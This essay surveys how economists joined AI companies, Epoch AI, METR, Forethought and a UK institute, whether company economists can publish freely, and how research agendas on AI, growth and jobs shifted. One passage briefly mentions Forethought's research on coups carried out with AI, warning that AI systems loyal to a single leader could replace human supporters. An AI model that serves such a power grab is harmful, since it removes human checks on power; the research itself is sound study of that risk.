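| Epoch AI | $100,000–$250,000 | Mostly public sources and its own estimates | Public by default, with some private reports for clients | Trammell has a second post at Stanford |
| OpenAI | $266,000–$385,000 plus equity | Large private datasets | Papers, reports and briefings are part of the job | Chatterji is on leave from Duke |
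| Anthropic | Unclear | Records of how people use Claude | Working papers and usage data | Jones and Korinek are on leave |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Unclear | Publications are part of the job | Imas is on leave |
| UK AI Economics Institute | None given | Company data, possibly tax and official survey records | "Selected analysis" | Johnson also co-directs a center at MIT |

Private data is probably the companies' biggest attraction after money, but it may be less useful for forecasting than economists expect. Mishkin told Tiku that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT don't show whether an employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. To learn that, economists would have to watch a company redesign its workflow. The British institute may be better placed to do this, because more than 20 large employers, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share data on how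 they use AI at work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also promised to share insights about AI use, though their joint statement with the government doesn't commit them to share any particular dataset.

Small nonprofits have an advantage in recruiting economists who want to publish. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* lists publishing all research by default among the organization's commitments. Companies vary widely. In 2019 Athey and Luca observed that Amazon actively discouraged academic publishing, while many of Microsoft's economists worked in research centers. AI companies seem closer to the Microsoft model so far.

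Epoch and METR could still recruit in this market. Trammell and Juniewicz joined Epoch when AI companies were hiring the most. Sevilla said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work would do more good. But all three already cared about forecasting AI, and the pay gap matters more for labor economists or statisticians who could work on many other things.

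### Is AI economics moving out of universities?

In June 2026 The Economist profiled the most "AGI-pilled" economists, those most convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. According to Windfall Trust, they included academics, nonprofit leaders and the head of the UK institute. A similar list a few years earlier would have been almost entirely academic, because the companies and the government had no comparable teams and the nonprofits employed few economists. The profile and the hires Google and Anthropic made that spring and summer are consistent with AI economics moving out of universities.

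The move out of universities looks only partial, though. Imas, Jones and Korinek can all return to theirs, and Johnson never left his. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and many other academics commented on Anthropic's scenario paper, as did Cunningham at METR. Universities also still produce some of the most closely watched evidence. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a revised study of how AI affects employment, using more data. It found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it attributes to AI among young workers had widened to 19%. Senior academics also remain interested in the subject, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed the July statement calling for preparation for AI's economic effects.

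Universities have lost some of their claim on economists' time. A professor on leave at Anthropic isn't supervising doctoral students or reviewing a nonprofit's draft on the same terms as before. This could affect groups like Forethought, which depend on academic co-authors, more than being outbid for staff.

### Are company economists independent?

Some people worry that these economists will not be free to publish bad news. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organization on AI and work, told Tiku that she expected the new hires to push for more data. But few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, so it would be a loss if they could not speak freely.

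Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, more bluntly compared the situation to working for Exxon and writing about climate change. He said he had received policy papers from former academics whose new tech employers would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so the claim cannot be checked.

Cunningham left OpenAI accusing it of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied the accusation, and a spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. Even if it has, a larger team can still hold back unwelcome results. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. He came close to conceding that OpenAI's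 economists work under constraints that a university would not impose.

Zoë Hitzig's case shows that company researchers can publicly criticize their employers, at least when they resign. She left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and explained in the New York Times why she doubted the company would keep its promises about ads, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. She then joined Anthropic, where her job is to connect economic research to how the company trains its models.

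The influence may also reach people who never take a company job. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said most of the people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some thought of working for Anthropic one day, and that this could narrow what they chose to study or recommend. Casper has promised never to work for a big tech company, but would accept an AI company's money if it came through a third party. Anthropic has pledged $350 million for economic research and retraining, about seven times the total Open Philanthropy has given Epoch.

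The companies say they are supplying evidence that governments badly need. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, said its research produces "better data for the world" even when the findings are bad for AI. Chatterji argued that publishing quickly helps policymakers while they can still act. When Korinek began advising Anthropic, he said he wanted to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating".

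The scenario paper is some evidence for Clark's claim, since a company that wanted only good news would not publish a scenario with mass unemployment among office workers. But this is a fairly easy test of the claim, because the scenarios are hypothetical, Korinek and colleagues state that the views are their own, and a warning that AI could transform the economy also promotes the product as powerful. Anthropic was already running commercials about whether AI would take almost all the jobs. Publishing evidence that particular workers had lost their jobs because of Claude would be much more awkward.

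Nonprofits face a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics test, and Epoch at first disclosed this only to contributors who asked. Epoch later called this a mistake and admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind paid for Epoch's report on AI in 2030. Epoch now publishes lists of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest.

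## How research agendas changed and whether hiring was the cause

Epoch and Open Philanthropy were writing about economic growth before they worked closely with economists, and so was Tom Davidson before he joined Forethought. Hiring therefore can't explain why these groups became interested in growth. It could still explain changes in what they ask, how they work or where they publish.

### Epoch's publications before and after

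Epoch AI sorted 18 of its outputs from 2023 by subject. Ten were about trends in machine learning, three about algorithmic progress, and only two about the economics of AI. Those two were the review of explosive growth and a survey of attempts to predict which tasks AI will automate. The survey found that different methods give very different answers.

Two short samples from 2026 allow a rough comparison. In March, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed ten items from the weeks around Isabel Juniewicz's arrival. In early December, Epoch AI listed ten from about five months after Phil Trammell's. Sorted by main subject, the three lists look like this:

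| Main subject | 2023 (18 items) | Feb 6–Mar 12, 2026 (10) | Nov 4–Dec 3, 2026 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, jobs and automation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spending, revenue and prices in the AI industry | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chips and data centers | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Everything else, mainly AI models and their abilities | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Some items could go in more than one row. In November, Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The table lists this as a test of abilities, though it is also relevant to jobs. Even so, growth and jobs clearly did not come to dominate the list after the economists arrived.

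The samples miss the summer, when Epoch published most of its economists' larger pieces. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists ten items between May 20 and October 6, 2026, compared with two in all of 2023. But Epoch now publishes far more overall, with over a hundred outputs in 2025. At that pace, ten items would be about a quarter of its output in those 20 weeks, compared with a ninth in 2023. The new topic is also broader than the old one, since it includes an estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips could run. So Epoch publishes much more economics than it did, but the share of its output that is economics may have risen only modestly.

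Epoch AI's longer publications had changed even less by the time its economists arrived. In March 2026, Epoch labeled 5 of its 90 reports, papers, viewpoints and updates as economics of AI and 32 as compute. That count excludes newsletters and short data pieces, where its staff had done a lot of their writing about the economy.

### Priorities at Forethought and Open Philanthropy

Forethought took its present form after 2023, so it has no earlier agenda to compare with its current one. Its *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* lists four current subjects: how AI and technology might develop, how to avoid coups carried out with AI, which uses of AI could help with other problems, and what a very good future would look like. Economics is not named on the list, though growth theory belongs under the first subject.

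Forethought's featured research gives the same impression. Of the five pieces, all from 2025, only Eth and Davidson's review of software progress relies on growth theory. Davidson also co-wrote the piece on coups, which warns that AI systems loyal to a single leader would remove the need for human supporters. None of Davidson's university co-authors on the growth paper wrote any of the five.

Those co-authors mostly changed Davidson's method. His takeoff model relied on simulations with many uncertain inputs, but with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek he derived a condition that a reader can check by hand. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar at METR when they broke AI progress into elasticities that researchers could in principle measure.

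The collaboration also gave Davidson a new outlet, the NBER working paper series, through Korinek. Epoch was trying to reach economists well before it employed Juniewicz or Trammell. In 2023 its staff presented at economics of AI seminars at the University of Virginia and MIT. Its economists now publish mainly on Epoch's own website, so hiring them has changed where Epoch's work appears less than co-authors changed where Forethought's work appears.

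Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still wants to know when transformative AI will arrive, as it did in 2021. According to Epoch AI, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's AI governance and policy work, called AI timelines "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking in Epoch's 2025 reader survey. He said the funder was updating its analysis of timelines and often took numbers from Epoch's reports. Its funding has changed more clearly. It now names the economics of AI as a field to build, and its global health side is paying for work on preparing poorer countries for transformative AI.

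Open Philanthropy is also the closest thing to a control group. In 2024 it hired three people with economics doctorates to work on subjects other than AI, and its own modeling of AI and growth shrank soon afterward. Employing economists evidently does little to change an AI research agenda if they aren't asked to work on AI.

### Did the economists set Epoch's agenda?

Epoch AI planned its growth modeling before it looked for an economist to do it. By its own account, it worked throughout 2023 on a model of AI and growth, starting from Davidson's takeoff model and adding more realistic investment. It planned to release the model in 2024 and then hold workshops for economists in governments and universities. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* compared the plan to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, which became a standard tool in climate policy. Epoch said it took on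 the project because major economists had not yet engaged in depth with AI that could automate many of today's tasks.

The job advertisement fits this order of events. In it, Epoch AI already named the integrated assessment model that became GATE, and most of the other projects it suggested continued work its staff had begun. By spring 2024, Epoch AI's *All articles* included a study of how to divide computing power between training models and running them, and the 2023 survey on automation. Epoch AI also invited the new researcher to help steer the research program, so it was at least open to changing its plans, but it wanted an economist to carry out GATE, a project it had already chosen.

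The evidence for 2026 is different. On January 16, six weeks before Juniewicz's first listed work, Epoch published its plans for the year. Its three priorities were data, benchmarks, and a mixture of research and consulting. Growth modeling was not among them, probably because the people who had led it had left for Mechanize. Comparing the plan with what Epoch later published gives some idea of which subjects the economists added:

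| Published in 2026 | In the January plan? | Trammell or Juniewicz an author? |
|---|---|---|
| June: ways to redistribute capital after AGI | No | Yes |
| June: a list of research tasks for tracking AI's takeover of AI research | The general subject | No |
| July: limits on parallel research | The general subject | Yes |
| August: a survey of workers who delegate to AI | Under consideration | No |
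| August: Nvidia's missing contribution to GDP | No | Yes |
| September: how fast the price of AI performance is falling | If a funder paid for it | No |

Trammell and his co-authors wrote both pieces that had no counterpart in the plan. The sample is small and no plan lists everything, but this is what one would expect if the economists had brought some of the questions with them.

The question of who owns capital also came up before Trammell joined Epoch, when he wrote "Capital in the 22nd Century" with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The news digest *GD roundup 4 inference monopolies and AI Jesus* called the piece probably the biggest recent news and said it had provoked a great many reactions. Trammell then brought the question to both organizations, discussing inequality on Forethought's podcast in the spring and writing about redistribution for Epoch in June.

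But Epoch also chose whom to hire. Economists were guests on at least two of the first six episodes of its podcast, *Epoch After Hours* (Trammell in October 2025 and Luis Garicano that December). By the time Trammell joined, Epoch knew what he worked on and presumably wanted more of it. In that sense, the agenda partly preceded the hiring here as well, even though it wasn't in the published plan.

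The growing size of the AI industry probably explains some of the rest. After GPT-4 was released in March 2023, capital spending by five of the largest technology companies rose by an average of 72% per year, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. When the amounts were so much smaller, an error in how statisticians count Nvidia's exports would hardly have been worth a report.

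Analysts at J.P. Morgan, EY and Goldman Sachs had already tried to explain why AI added so little to measured GDP, without any help from Epoch's hires. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, appointed Charles Jones to co-lead a task force on productivity and jobs, one of five reviewing the central bank's work, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. If Epoch had hired no economists, it would probably still have tracked AI spending and surveyed workers. It seems less likely that it would have found the gap in the export accounts, because finding it took some knowledge of how statisticians compile GDP.

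The size of the industry can't be the whole explanation, since most economists have seen the same figures and carried on with other work. In June 2026, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* found that most academic economists seemed "oddly uninterested" in studying AI's impact. The industry's size also doesn't explain Epoch's growth modeling, which began before the spending boom and faded while spending was rising quickly.

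The effect of hiring on research agendas therefore varied by subject. Forecasters had set the growth agenda, which economists carried out and refined. Economists changed the agenda on ownership and inequality, mainly through Trammell. The boom made the question of GDP important, and the economists were able to answer it.

### What economists took from the forecasters

The forecasters also influenced the economists, and in some ways this is easier to see. Epoch launched its Capabilities Index in October 2025, and within a year Cunningham and colleagues were using it to measure capability in their paper on recursive self-improvement.

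This makes the economists dependent on a measure they don't control. In November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index to estimate uncertainty better. The economists state their threshold as a 15% gain in research effort per point, so if a point changes meaning, they will have to recalculate the threshold.

Government economists use Epoch's work too. The Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch's 2024 report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, and a Federal Reserve note on AI competition cited Epoch in October 2025. The economists needed figures on computing power that official statistics don't provide, and their use of Epoch's work doesn't show that they accepted its views on growth.

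More surprisingly, economists now study the intelligence explosion itself. In 2021 Davidson had to ask skeptical economists to comment on the idea. By 2026 nine economists were writing a joint paper about when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, and Korinek had co-written one about when AI progress would make economic growth explode. Most of these economists did not work for a forecasting organization when they took up the subject, so hiring alone can't explain this change either.

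A wider group endorsed a milder version of the forecasters' concerns on July 13, 2026, in a statement called "We Must Act Now". It makes three points:

- AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses as well as large gains in living standards.
- People in economics, government and the technology industry should start now on studying what this would mean for the economy, and on building institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

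Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that the signers included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The title comes from Korinek, who said it was extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next. Even the skeptical Daron Acemoglu said he was happy to join a call to redirect AI so that it works for workers and society.

The first two points are close to what the forecasters had been saying for years, and it would have been hard to imagine so many leading economists signing them in 2021. But the points are hedged with "may" and "could" and give no growth rate. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed less than five months earlier, expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI progressed rapidly, and someone with that view could still sign. The aim of making AI complement people also came from economists such as Acemoglu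 and Brynjolfsson, not from the forecasters' models, most of which take full automation as their end point.

### What should economists study?

People who agree that economists should work on transformative AI can still disagree about which part of it to work on. Joel Becker of METR has the most definite view. He had a junior research job in academic economics in Boston until March 2020 and now identifies as a former economist.

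Becker (2026), in *Economists, mobilize*, prioritizes three questions: how long it will be before AI can sharply speed up AI research, whether and how soon something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do given the answers. Becker thinks studies of how "yesterday's AI" affects particular workers and companies are much less important. In this view, research on jobs and the spread of AI matters mainly where it bears on the productive capacity that the leading AI companies may soon control.

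Cunningham puts the chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at more than 10%, and thinks economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. Becker adds that progress shows no sign of slowing and that the people who have thought about it most expect a dramatic acceleration within a few years. Some basic questions have had so little attention that an economist could quickly make a leading contribution. Becker also urges economists to say all this publicly, even if colleagues think they are cranks, because others who privately agree may then speak up. Becker says some tenured professors in top-ten departments already agree in private, but this cannot be checked.

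*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) covers a much wider range of topics. It lists nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (how countries use economic strength against each other), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and the dynamics of the transition. Growth, innovation and safety overlap with Becker's questions. The paper does not list the timing of transformative AI as a separate challenge.

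They want to understand how transformative AI could reshape economic models, institutions and policies, and much of that work would be necessary whenever such AI arrived. Even if a finance ministry knew the exact year machines would take over most work, it would still have to replace taxes on wages. Economists also have long experience with taxes and inequality, whereas forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on data held by AI companies. The three economists clearly hoped to reach technologists as well, since they published a version of the agenda in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The magazine had also published Epoch's 2023 appeal for AI developers to report their computing power.

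Becker's ranking makes most sense for a group like METR, which has few staff and has to judge soon whether AI research is undergoing a runaway acceleration. It is less convincing as advice to the whole profession. There are thousands of academic economists, and if the acceleration comes later than Becker expects, or never comes, work on distribution and well-being will have been at least as useful. Cunningham's 10% is a good reason for many more economists to study the subject, but not for nearly all of them to study the same part of it.

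There is also a case for studying the effects of AI already in use. In October 2025 a researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) answered economists who think research on AI and jobs is too crowded and has little new to say, writing that they had never seen such a mismatch between the demand for research on a topic and the supply of it. AI probably had only a small effect on total employment then, but it might already have been reducing hiring for entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which follows 4.6 million workers, has since shown employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. A government that waited for the effect to appear in national totals might respond too late to help these workers.

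Forecasts of job losses also depend on facts that economists could observe now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the forecasts diverge because they rest on different guesses about how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it substitutes for people, and how companies and workers adapt. Better evidence on how AI spreads and what it replaces would narrow the range of forecasts, even if nobody could predict the next model.

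That evidence is hard to get because economists don't agree on which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure a week before the July statement. Two use records of what people do with Claude or Microsoft Copilot. The others rely on experts' judgments, on ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, or on AI skills mentioned in job postings. These three give higher estimates because they ignore whether anyone has adopted AI or would find it worth the cost. The five measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A finding of job losses among "exposed" workers may therefore depend on which measure the study used.

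Becker's disagreement with labor economists is narrower than the phrase "yesterday's AI" suggests. Becker wants randomized trials of AI on real technical work and surveys that follow the same technical workers over time, and both would study AI that already exists. Becker and labor economists differ mostly in whom they would study. Becker cares about engineers and researchers because their productivity affects how fast AI improves, while labor economists are usually interested in other workers.

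Measuring the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work would help both forecasters and labor economists. Forecasters had to borrow a figure for GATE from studies of ordinary machines, and labor economists need one to predict wages. Economists could estimate it by running trials inside companies, giving some teams AI for only part of their work and measuring how much those teams' total output rises. They would have to repeat the trials as the models improve, because the estimate could change if much better AI replaced the people it now assists.
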